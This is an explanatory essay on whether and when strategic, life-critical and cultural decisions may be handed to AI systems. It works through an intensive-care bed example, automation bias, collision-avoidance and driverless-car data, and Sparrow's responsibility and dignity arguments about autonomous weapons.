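# Limits on handing strategic, cultural and life-critical decisions to AI systems, and how pressure wears them down

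## Advice, approval and authority: what it means to hand over a decision

Limits on AI decision-making are rules that keep certain choices with people, regardless of what an AI system might be able to do. Governments, churches, professions and companies have declared such limits, mostly for choices that commit a whole state or institution, affect whether someone lives or dies, or shape what a community believes or preserves. Agreement is widest on nuclear weapons. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) lists commitments to human control from all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and similar statements from India and Pakistan. However, these states have not agreed on a definition of what AI may do in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers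 are not holding talks on how to enforce human control.

The strictest limit is a hard prohibition, a rule that bars AI authority over a class of decisions with no exception for good results or emergencies. An AI system has authority over a decision when its output takes effect without a person deciding. Decision support is AI output that informs or recommends a choice that a person is supposed to make. Supporters of hard prohibitions hold that a person ought to make certain choices even where a machine would choose well. Opponents answer that exhausted, frightened or rushed people often choose badly, so a rule that requires them to decide can lead to deaths. Both sides assume that anyone can tell advice from authority, which is not so easy in a hospital at night.

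### One bed, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Mr Costa, 46, has severe pneumonia. His chance of survival is 90% with the bed and 60% without it. Mrs Lund, 71, has sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection. Her chance is 35% with the bed and 10% without it. Dr Amin is in charge of the unit tonight.

Real cases look much like this. In *Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit*, Scully, Goldberg and Sade (2025) describe a unit director with two cancer patients and only one bed left, after a trauma patient took the other. Two surgeons commenting on the case reach opposite conclusions. Patients turned away from a full unit will probably suffer more illness and death, according to *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 article on very old patients.

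The expected number of survivors is slightly higher if Mr Costa gets the bed (0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00) than if Mrs Lund does (0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95). If nobody gets it, the number is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. But a doctor who thinks the bed should go to whoever is worse off without it would choose Mrs Lund, and these figures do not show that the doctor is wrong.

An AI system could enter this decision in five ways.

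| Arrangement | Who chooses the patient | Who books the transfer | If Dr Amin does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies facts | Dr Amin | Dr Amin | The bed stays empty |
| AI recommends | Dr Amin | Dr Amin | The bed stays empty |
| AI acts after approval | Dr Amin | The system | The bed stays empty |
| AI acts unless stopped | The system, subject to her veto | The system | The system's choice stands |
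| AI acts alone | The system | The system | The system's choice stands |

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) sort automation by the same two questions, who decides and who acts. Their scale, adapted from the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris, starts with no AI and groups every kind of suggestion into one level.

Suppose first that ward staff can keep both patients stable for an hour. Then suppose that both collapse together, with the same odds, and the only transfer team must leave for one of the two wards within thirty seconds.

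When the system only supplies facts, Dr Amin sees test results and survival estimates and decides for herself. In an hour she can examine both patients, ring a colleague and talk to the families, but in thirty seconds she reads perhaps two lines about each patient, chosen by whoever designed the screen. Gaps on the screen matter too, because clinicians tend to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, according to *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI.

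If the system recommends Mr Costa, Dr Amin still makes the decision and books the transfer. With an hour, she can examine the reasons for the recommendation, find that it rests on a margin of 0.05 lives and a rule that counts only survivors, and reject the rule. If she has only thirty seconds, she can follow the recommendation or her instinct, but she can't check either.

If the system acts after approval, it prepares the transfer and Dr Amin releases it with one press. When she has an hour to decide, this is little more than a recommendation with the paperwork done. When she has thirty seconds, "yes" is easier than "no", because "yes" sends the team at once while "no" leaves her to arrange Mrs Lund's transfer by hand. If she is busy with a third patient and presses nothing, nobody gets the bed. A system's fail-safe default is what it does when no authorised person responds in time. On the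 figures above, this default saves 0.25 to 0.30 fewer expected lives than sending the team to either patient.

A system that acts unless stopped has the opposite default. It tells Dr Amin that the bed will go to Mr Costa and sends the team unless she objects. If she notices the message and has an hour to respond, she can think as carefully as before. With only thirty seconds and a third patient, she will probably miss it, and the machine will have made the choice, though someone will still get the bed.

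When the system acts alone, it assigns the bed in both versions and Dr Amin finds out afterwards. People made their choices months earlier, when somebody at the hospital bought the system and somebody set its rule. The allocations may also fail to match the intended rule, which is a particular worry with large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that such models identify moral responsibility about as accurately as people do, but their allocations of scarce medical resources do not follow those judgements.

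Choudhuri and colleagues mark two boundaries on their scale. The action boundary lies between recommending and acting after approval, where the system goes from advising to doing the work. The decision-making boundary lies between approval and veto, where a person's sign-off goes from required to optional. AI authority begins there, at least formally. But a doctor who has thirty seconds to review a recommendation and can approve it with one easy button has hardly decided anything. Many people therefore ask for meaningful human control, in which the person has the time, information, power and understanding to decide otherwise.

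Military writers call a human "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person authorises it, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself but a person can stop it. Dr Amin is in the loop if the transfer needs her approval, and on the loop if it goes ahead unless she halts it. She is out of the loop if the system makes the transfer and she cannot stop it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch, because a person selected the target. Contrary to a common belief, the primer says, US policy does not prohibit weapons that pick and attack targets with no further human intervention, but it does require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.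 Usage is even looser outside the Pentagon, where people routinely conflate the categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive containing the official wording to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

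None of the five arrangements depends on how capable the system is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A hospital could buy the best system on the market and limit it to recommendations. Hard prohibitions rely on that separation. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* applies it to one kind of expert work, the systematic analysis of texts, and names three "non-delegable junctures" that stay with people regardless of the system's capability. One is choosing the specialist knowledge that the analysis draws on.

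### Strategic, life-critical and cultural decisions

A strategic decision commits a state or large institution to a course with wide and lasting effects. An order to use nuclear weapons is a clear example. A program that answers a computer intrusion by disabling the attacker's network is a borderline case, because its engineers may consider the response routine defence while the government on the other side considers it an act of war. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber capabilities.

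A life-critical decision is a choice on which a person's death or survival directly depends. Dr Amin's decision is one. Missile defence aboard a ship is harder to classify because the target is another machine, but the crew's lives still depend on the interception, and the system could kill passengers if it mistook their aircraft for a missile. In the original 2012 text of its directive, the Department of Defense let human-supervised systems intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed bases and vessels, but not select people as targets. The wording suggests that the Pentagon accepted a human on the loop for this task because a sailor cannot approve every shot when a dozen missiles arrive at once.

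A cultural decision settles what a community believes, teaches, honours or preserves. A church's ruling on whether a doctrine belongs in its creed is a clear example. A borderline example is an archive that has ten thousand decaying tapes and the money to copy two thousand, and uses software to rank them by physical condition. The ranking seems technical, but it could leave the last recordings of a dialect uncopied, and they would be lost as the tapes decay.

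Such decisions are hard to undo. Nobody can revive a patient who has died or copy a tape that has disintegrated, and a church that reverses a ruling may do so too late for the members who left over it. People also expect someone to answer for the outcome, whether a president, Dr Amin or the head of the archive.

These decisions also depend on disputed values, and more data would not settle the dispute. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, argues that high stakes alone cannot determine what people may delegate, since AI systems already trade stocks and drive cars. He asks instead whether the options can be measured on a single scale. One case where he doubts they can is the choice between giving scarce health resources to the worst off and giving them to those who would benefit most. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a choice hard when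 neither option is better and yet the two are not equal. If the two patients' claims were exactly equal, one extra percentage point of survival for Mr Costa should make his claim the stronger one, so if Dr Amin is still torn after that change, the claims were not equal.

Sade, closing the discussion in Scully and colleagues, suggests a coin toss as a reasonable way to choose between two patients with equal claims. On Kozlovski's account, a coin toss suits only equal options, and a hard choice requires a person or a society to commit to one value over another. That is a serious reason to keep people in charge, but it may not fully support his conclusion. A hospital could commit in advance by writing "worst off first" into the system's rules, and it is not obvious that someone has to commit again for each patient.

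The domains differ most in urgency. A church can argue over a doctrine for decades, so a machine's speed matters little there, while a president under attack may have minutes and Dr Amin has seconds. The domains also differ in how much evidence there is about past decisions. Intensive-care units often turn patients away. *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage*, a 2014 study, cites refusal rates between 24% and 57%. A hospital could in principle learn from what happened to those patients, although according to the study few researchers have followed them up. There is no comparable record for nuclear war, and a ruling on doctrine has no outcome by which to judge it.

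### Two errors and three kinds of pressure

A person who keeps the decision can still misuse the machine's output in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Dr Amin shows this bias if she sends the team to Mr Costa because his name is on the screen, even though the chart in her hand gives her good reason to doubt the screen.

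Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated output that a person would do better to follow. Dr Amin shows it if she overrules a sound recommendation simply because a computer produced it.

Automation bias has the longer history. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), and later found it in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, says it is often the more dangerous of the two errors. It is not always the more common one. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a West Point sample and a sample of the general public both rejected correct advice far more often than they followed incorrect advice.

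Pressure affects these errors, but the word can mean different things, including a short deadline and acute stress. A short deadline takes away the time to check, whatever the person's state of mind. Acute stress is a state of body and mind that can occur without a deadline. Bed allocation is among the most difficult and stressful parts of intensive-care work, according to the 2014 triage study, and Dr Amin might feel that strain for the full hour. A well-drilled gunner may meet a ten-second deadline calmly.

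Hospital doctors often face deadlines and stress together. *Ethische Grenzentscheidungen in der Intensivmedizin* (Scherr and Buehler, 2024), a German article on ethical borderline cases in intensive care, describes doctors who must decide under time pressure and with incomplete information. When such a decision goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether lack of time or stress was the cause. The remedies differ, because training may help a doctor cope with stress but will not give her more time.

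Competition puts pressure on institutions over months or years, and the person at the bedside or the console may never feel it. It changes the arrangement before any particular decision comes up. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior US defence officials have said the country may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A hospital chain that has to match a cheaper rival could similarly move from approval to veto without any emergency.

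A heavy workload can also push individuals towards delegation. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 448 professional developers at Microsoft and found that the more mental effort a task demanded, the more willing developers were to let AI make decisions in it. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf. Software work differs from intensive care, and the survey recorded what developers said they would accept, which may differ from what they do under pressure. Still, the result suggests that people may be most willing to hand over decisions in their most demanding work.

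The disputes over these limits come down to three questions. The first is why AI should be denied authority at all, if a system might choose as well as Dr Amin or better. The second is what a ban forbids, since approval can become a formality when a person has only thirty seconds to give it. The third is whether people can keep to the ban under pressure from deadlines, fear and rivals.

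## Fixed bans and case-by-case judgement

Supporters of a hard prohibition can admit that an AI system would sometimes choose better than Dr Amin. Their worry is that people will not reliably recognise those occasions when they arise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can undo certain mistakes in these decisions.
2. Pressure corrupts people's judgement of when an exception is due.
3. So a rule that people settle in calm does better than their judgement in a crisis.

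Objections from responsibility and human dignity are separate, since they would apply even to a machine that never erred.

It makes sense to give up some expected benefit to avoid a mistake that can't be corrected later. Letting software launch a missile carries that risk, while a shop that lets software set its prices can change them back the next morning. But refusing to use AI can also be irreversible, as when Dr Amin misses a request for approval and a patient dies while the bed stays empty. Irreversibility therefore supports a ban only where wrongly using AI does more lasting damage than wrongly refusing it. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, but much less so for an intensive-care bed, where someone may die either way.

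The premise about pressure concerns the official who must decide whether a crisis justifies an exception. That official is short of time and probably frightened, and would be relieved to hand the problem over. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models the same choice under less pressure. A person can either spend attention understanding a problem or delegate it to an AI system without that effort. If the person misjudges how closely the system's choices match their own preferences, they will delegate at the wrong times.

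Institutions have their own reasons to delegate too much to AI systems. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a contested choice, such as safety against speed, causes friction inside an organisation, and that an AI system whose vendor has already ruled out some of the options removes this friction. Organisations would then tend to delegate their most contested decisions, and might slowly lose the ability to settle them. The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but if it is right, a series of individually reasonable exceptions could end with AI systems deciding the matters that people most wanted to keep for themselves.

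The argument for a fixed ban is incomplete, though, because a ban settles only whether the machine should decide. Officials under pressure must still decide what to do, which is harder. In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes themselves decided to shoot down an airliner they had mistaken for an attacker. Anyone who supports a ban because people judge badly under pressure needs a further reason to trust those people with the decision itself.

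### How often would an exception help?

An example with invented figures makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose officials may lift the ban in a crisis, and an exception counts as justified if the AI would in fact do better than the people it replaces. Officials grant 90% of the justified exceptions and 10% of the unjustified ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 crises.

| | AI authority would help in 1 crisis in 100 | AI authority would help in 30 crises in 100 |
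|---|---|---|
| Justified exceptions granted | 9 of 10 | 270 of 300 |
| Unjustified exceptions granted | 99 of 990 | 70 of 700 |
| Share of granted exceptions that are justified | 8% | 79% |
| Wrong calls if officials judge each case | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong calls under a ban with no exceptions | 10 | 300 |

These officials are right nine times out of ten. If AI would help in only 10 of 1,000 crises, they grant 108 exceptions, and 99 of those are mistakes, for the same reason that most positive results in screening for a rare disease are false alarms. A ban does far better in this case, with 10 wrong decisions against the officials' 100. If AI would help in 30 crises out of 100, the ban makes three times as many wrong decisions as the officials. The two policies do equally well when AI would help in one crisis in ten.

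That comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. Where justified exceptions are rare, officials grant eleven unjustified ones for each justified one, so discretion is worth having only if the average justified exception does more than eleven times as much good as an unjustified one does harm. In the other column, it only has to do about a quarter as much good. Irreversibility matters here because it can make an unjustified exception enormously harmful.

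Suppose pressure makes the officials worse at judging exceptions to the ban, so that they grant 70% of justified ones and 30% of unjustified ones. Even if AI would help in 300 of 1,000 crises, they would grant 210 justified exceptions and 210 unjustified ones, so half of the exceptions they grant would be mistakes.

So the argument for a ban depends heavily on how often AI authority would help, which varies a great deal between decisions and rises as systems improve. Preferring rules set before a crisis doesn't necessarily mean preferring a ban, because if AI would help often enough, a rule of always letting it decide works better. For example, if AI would do better in 95 crises out of 100, that rule would produce 50 wrong calls in 1,000, while the original officials would still produce 100 and a ban would produce 950.

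### When nobody can act in time

The objection to a ban is strongest where the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, or where no person can act. Automatic ground-collision avoidance is the clearest example. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or focused too closely on a target. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), such collisions account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths in the US Air Force's historical data.

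Engineers first tried warning pilots of ground collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that warnings have saved many lives but are useless to a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented. The automatic system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain and, if a collision is about to happen, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Slower civilian aircraft cannot climb as steeply, so their version also has to choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

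AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, so its count is not independent, but the FAA VAIL Project also reports that the F-16 had no accidents of the kind the system is designed to prevent in more than eight years after the Air Force installed it. If a rule had required the pilot to approve each recovery, several of those 12 people would presumably have died.

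According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, pilots were so adamant about having final authority over automatic ground collision avoidance that the test team at first let them override the system at all times. Their attitude changed only after extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, proposes a compromise for small civilian aircraft. The system must work without any human action, since the pilot may be incapacitated, but a pilot who is able to act must be able to disconnect it and take over. The report also accepts that every such system has some chance of causing harm, and weighs that chance against the deaths the system would prevent.

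The designers rank "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and avoiding collisions last, which may surprise people. If the system cannot verify its sensor readings, it does nothing. Otherwise it waits until the last moment, when a crash is almost certain unless it acts. In terms of the calculation above, the designers have confined AI authority to a class of crises in which it nearly always helps.

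This example is hard to apply to the rest of the debate. Everyone in the cockpit wants to avoid the mountain, so there is no dispute about values for a person to settle, whereas Dr Amin has two patients with competing claims. The system also need not use much AI, since LeClair and colleagues describe ways of choosing the manoeuvre that range from a simple lookup table to models trained on large data sets. A law that barred machines from all life-critical decisions would cover the system even if it used only a lookup table.

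### Driverless cars

Driving provides far more data. The robotaxi company Waymo compared its cars' crash rates over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 841 more injury-causing crashes over the same distance. If that is right, a ban on driverless cars would have led to roughly that many more injury-causing crashes over those miles.

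The figures come from Waymo, which sells the rides, and they cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The human benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the result does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The cars can also ask remote staff for help in confusing situations.

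The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, checked the comparison with its own method. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a human driver to report, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Crashes that a person would typically report to the police were 68% less frequent, but the result varied a lot by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco, while Austin, where the sample was small, had a rate 4% higher than for human drivers. The institute's president said the federal reporting system was not good enough for continuous monitoring if the service expands greatly. Even so, the independent analysis found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes as the earlier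 comparison, which is strong evidence that the benefit on city streets is real.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, but the cars kept entering work zones.

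The ban doesn't contradict the safety figures, which exclude freeways, but it does point to a weakness in averages. A low crash rate on city streets can coexist with a flaw that endangers road crews on freeways. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a flaw such as misreading a row of cones can recur wherever the same situation does, whereas a human driver's error is limited to that driver.

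### The white van

War is a harder test because the machine's error may kill the wrong person. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human override is the least trustworthy safeguard in exactly the situations where people most want it. In his example, a report links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see a white van. It could hold explosives or a family, and the only clues are its movements, its timing and how near it is to known threats.

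Santoro disputes the usual view that only a person on the spot can weigh such clues. He argues that if the clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. He responds similarly to the objection that combat is too varied for any training data, arguing that a situation that defeats a model trained on extensive operational data will probably defeat a tired operator too. He treats how many missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians as a question for doctrine and law, which commanders and designers should settle before the system is deployed. People would then monitor the system for signs of general failure but not intervene in its individual decisions.

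Like the prohibitionists, Santoro thinks people judge badly in a crisis and wants a rule settled beforehand, while they are calm, but his rule gives the machine authority.

Santoro gives no error rates for soldiers or machines, so he doesn't establish that the machine would do better with the van. And if the situation is too novel for either the soldier or the machine to judge, it doesn't follow that the machine should decide. A rule made in calm conditions could just as well require everyone to hold fire, unless holding fire is the more dangerous mistake. Santoro does show that people's poor decisions under stress are not enough to justify a ban.

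### Delegating to an agent with different values

Both sides need some way to tell when a system is good enough. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) use mathematics to study when a rational person should delegate to an agent whose values may differ from hers. Their paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, written for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what range of options it has, which they call its reach.

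Universal delegation means preferring the agent's choice to one's own in every possible decision. If the agent shares the person's values, this requires what the paper calls total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must expect the same:

E_person[*X* | E_agent(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every *X* and *t*.

If the agent's values may also differ from those of the person delegating, the condition for universal delegation becomes stricter and requires near-perfect alignment. Once she learned what the agent believes and wants, she would have to find that it agrees with all her firm preferences between one act and another. If they disagreed about even one pair of acts, she might someday face a choice between just those two, and she would want to make it herself.

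Delegating one type of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob has learned one value that the box does not contain, but opening it is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to Alice, and she cannot tell which. If she lets him decide, she gains about 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision. The paper's scoring differs somewhat but leads to the same conclusion. If the difference in values shrinks to half a unit in either direction, Bob leaves the box shut only when he has learned that it does not hold the 8, and Alice's average gain rises to 2.33. She should then delegate, even though Bob's values still differ from hers.

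An agent's reach, meaning the options available to it, can also justify handing it a decision. An unconscious pilot has no options, while the collision-avoidance system can still pull the aircraft up, so even a somewhat clumsy system is worth having. The paper adds that reach can also make things much worse if it gives the agent access to worse options.

These results assume that both parties are ideally rational, meaning that they update their beliefs by the rules of probability and maximise expected value. They also assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. The method for scoring delegation in advance covers only choices between accepting and rejecting a gamble. Herrmann and colleagues concede that neither people nor neural networks work this way, but argue that if universal delegation is hard to justify with a transparent and rational agent, it is even harder to justify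 with an opaque one.

That seems right for universal delegation. For narrow delegation, the result looks more permissive than it is because it assumes an ideal Alice who knows exactly how unsure she is about Bob. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* gives reason to doubt that real people know this, and an official with ten minutes to decide probably knows even less. The mathematics also counts against handing over "strategic decisions" as a single class, since authority to settle any of them comes close to universal delegation, whereas pulling an aircraft up before it hits a mountain is one well-understood problem.

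### Narrower bans

Supporters of prohibition can respond by narrowing the ban to certain types of decision. They would keep it where AI authority would seldom help and a mistake would be catastrophic, and allow standing authority where a system has a measured record, as in ground-collision avoidance. Nobody would have to judge exceptions during a crisis. However, the pressure would shift to how decisions are classified. "Imminent collision with terrain" is easy to define, but a government that wants its software to strike back at an intruder's network can call the strike routine defence.

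Reversibility is another test. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, argues that delegating to AI is an ordinary management decision, and recommends handing over tasks that are "bounded, observable, reversible, and supported by objective checks". He would keep final responsibility for safety-critical decisions and irreversible financial transactions with people. Read strictly, this would rule out automatic collision avoidance, which is safety-critical. It makes more sense to ask whether a person can reverse what the machine does. A pilot who comes round after an automatic pull-up can take back the controls, and Dr Amin can recall a transfer team in its first few minutes, but nobody can recall a missile. Even this test, if applied strictly, would ban cars that seem to prevent hundreds of injury crashes, because nobody can reverse a car's decision to swerve into a cyclist.

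Legislators could also give the ban a review date. Until then, the ban would allow no exceptions, so officials would never have to identify one under pressure. The review would keep a judgement about the systems of 2026 from binding people forever. Similarly, California's freeway order covers one kind of road and lasts only until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

A review needs evidence, which is hard to gather if the ban stops anyone from using the system. One solution is to run the system without showing its output to the people who decide, and record what it would have chosen. Dr Amin's hospital could do this for a year, although it would never learn how a patient who was refused the bed would have fared in it. For nuclear war, the only evidence would come from exercises and simulations. The review date could also fall during an emergency, when officials are least fit to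 reconsider the ban, so it should stay in force until they lift it after a review in calmer conditions.

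## Responsibility, dignity and legitimacy as reasons for a human decision

The case for a fixed ban rested on whether people or machines would make more mistakes, but Joseph Weizenbaum opposed some uses of computers even where the computer would be right. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about the proper limits of computing, in 1976. He held that however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

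In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review, Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he thought there was work computers ought not to do, such as making judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. In a passage reproduced in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he wrote that they might sometimes decide correctly, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

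Weizenbaum argued that the basis of a decision matters even when the decision is correct. He said a computer learns about the world differently from a person who grows up among other people, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. McCarthy, a founder of AI research, could see no objection to a computer psychotherapist that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that such a program would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and that he could not call this a cure. His reply is partly a prediction about patients, which evidence could refute. Later writers have looked for reasons that depend less on such predictions.

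In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted similar limits in a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It advises that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", but only "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. A stricter paragraph calls for "final human determination" wherever a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. Read literally, that would forbid a system that automatically steers an aircraft away from a mountain when the pilot is unconscious. States apply the text on a "voluntary" basis, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

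Pope Leo XIV allowed no such exceptions in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which is one of the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching. The Vatican presented it on 25 May 2026 (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*). PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* quotes Leo as writing that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. His reason is that moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". Philosophers have based separate arguments on responsibility and on recognition, neither of which needs a religious premise.

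### The responsibility gap

Responsibility for a machine usually depends on control over it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. If someone uses it normally and burns the house down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and injures a child while galloping around the flat. The parents did not teach it to gallop, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. The result may be a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm because the machine's own behaviour produced it.

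Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft under AI control that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the system recognised the surrender and calculated that prisoners would be too costly to guard. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A killing in war can be just only if some person can fairly answer for it.
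2. People can fairly answer only for what they control.
3. When a weapon really chooses its own targets, neither its programmers nor the commander who sends it controls the choice.
4. The weapon cannot answer for the killing either, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Matthias's examples all involve something going wrong, so his responsibility gap would mostly disappear if machines never erred. Sparrow's argument would still apply, because it covers every death in war, including lawful ones. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

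The weakest premise is that the commander lacks the necessary control. An officer who releases a weapon knowing some of its strikes will hit the wrong people has accepted that risk, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. The law already holds commanders responsible for some crimes they did not order but should have prevented. The officials who bought the weapon and the company that tested it also made choices. On this view, many people are responsible for a wrongful death, and the difficulty is dividing the blame among them.

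Sparrow replies that a shell makes no choices. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to punish the officer for the result. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but are not fully responsible for them, and whose commanders do not fully control them. He concludes that either nobody answers to the victims or the army punishes an officer for something beyond the officer's control.

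The comparison may support his opponents' case more than his own. People blame a commander who sends children into battle, and the blame seems fair because he sent them, even though he did not control each shot. A commander could likewise be held responsible for releasing a weapon whose limits testing had made clear, although it would be harsh to blame him for behaviour that no test had suggested. The responsibility gap is therefore real, but careful testing and a narrow task can shrink it.

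A manufacturer or government could agree to pay for whatever harm a machine does, and a state could require compensation by law, but neither step would make anyone blameworthy. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and UNESCO's Recommendation lets states assign responsibility to "existing legal entities" as well as to people. A payment would help a bereaved family, but they still would not know whether anybody had done wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call this missing blame the culpability gap and distinguish it from three others, including a gap in public accountability.

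Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, and he did not conclude that people should ban them. One of his cases is a program that looks for lung-cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. If the law required an expert to check each result, the program would be useless there. A patient might reasonably accept a gap in responsibility in return for a diagnosis. Sparrow's move from the gap to a ban depends on his premise that someone must answer for every killing in war, and that premise does not carry over easily to medicine. If Mr Costa dies after the hospital refuses him the bed, pneumonia has killed him. His family could still ask who set the allocation rule, and the hospital could probably name that person.

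### Respect for the person who dies

The argument from dignity would apply even if a commander signed for every death in advance. It says that people owe something to those they kill, and that a machine cannot provide it. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), develops the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war people must treat an enemy as a person and not simply as part of a situation to deal with:

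1. Even a lawful killing must show respect for the humanity of the person killed.
2. Only someone who can grasp what a death is can show that respect.
3. When an AI weapon selects a target, nobody who can grasp this decides that the target should die.
4. So the killing is wrong, even if the target is a lawful one.

Some older weapons also kill people whom no human specifically chose, which makes it hard to maintain that nobody has decided when an AI weapon kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If the decision to fire the missile or lay the mine is human enough, it is hard to see why the decision to release an AI weapon would not be. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

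Sparrow could accept that his argument condemns anti-personnel mines. *Killer Robots* had already suggested that they are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and most states had by then renounced them by treaty. Artillery and cruise missiles are harder for him because he does not propose to ban them. He concedes that an AI weapon may often be just a tool of the person who launches it, in which case a person does decide to kill.

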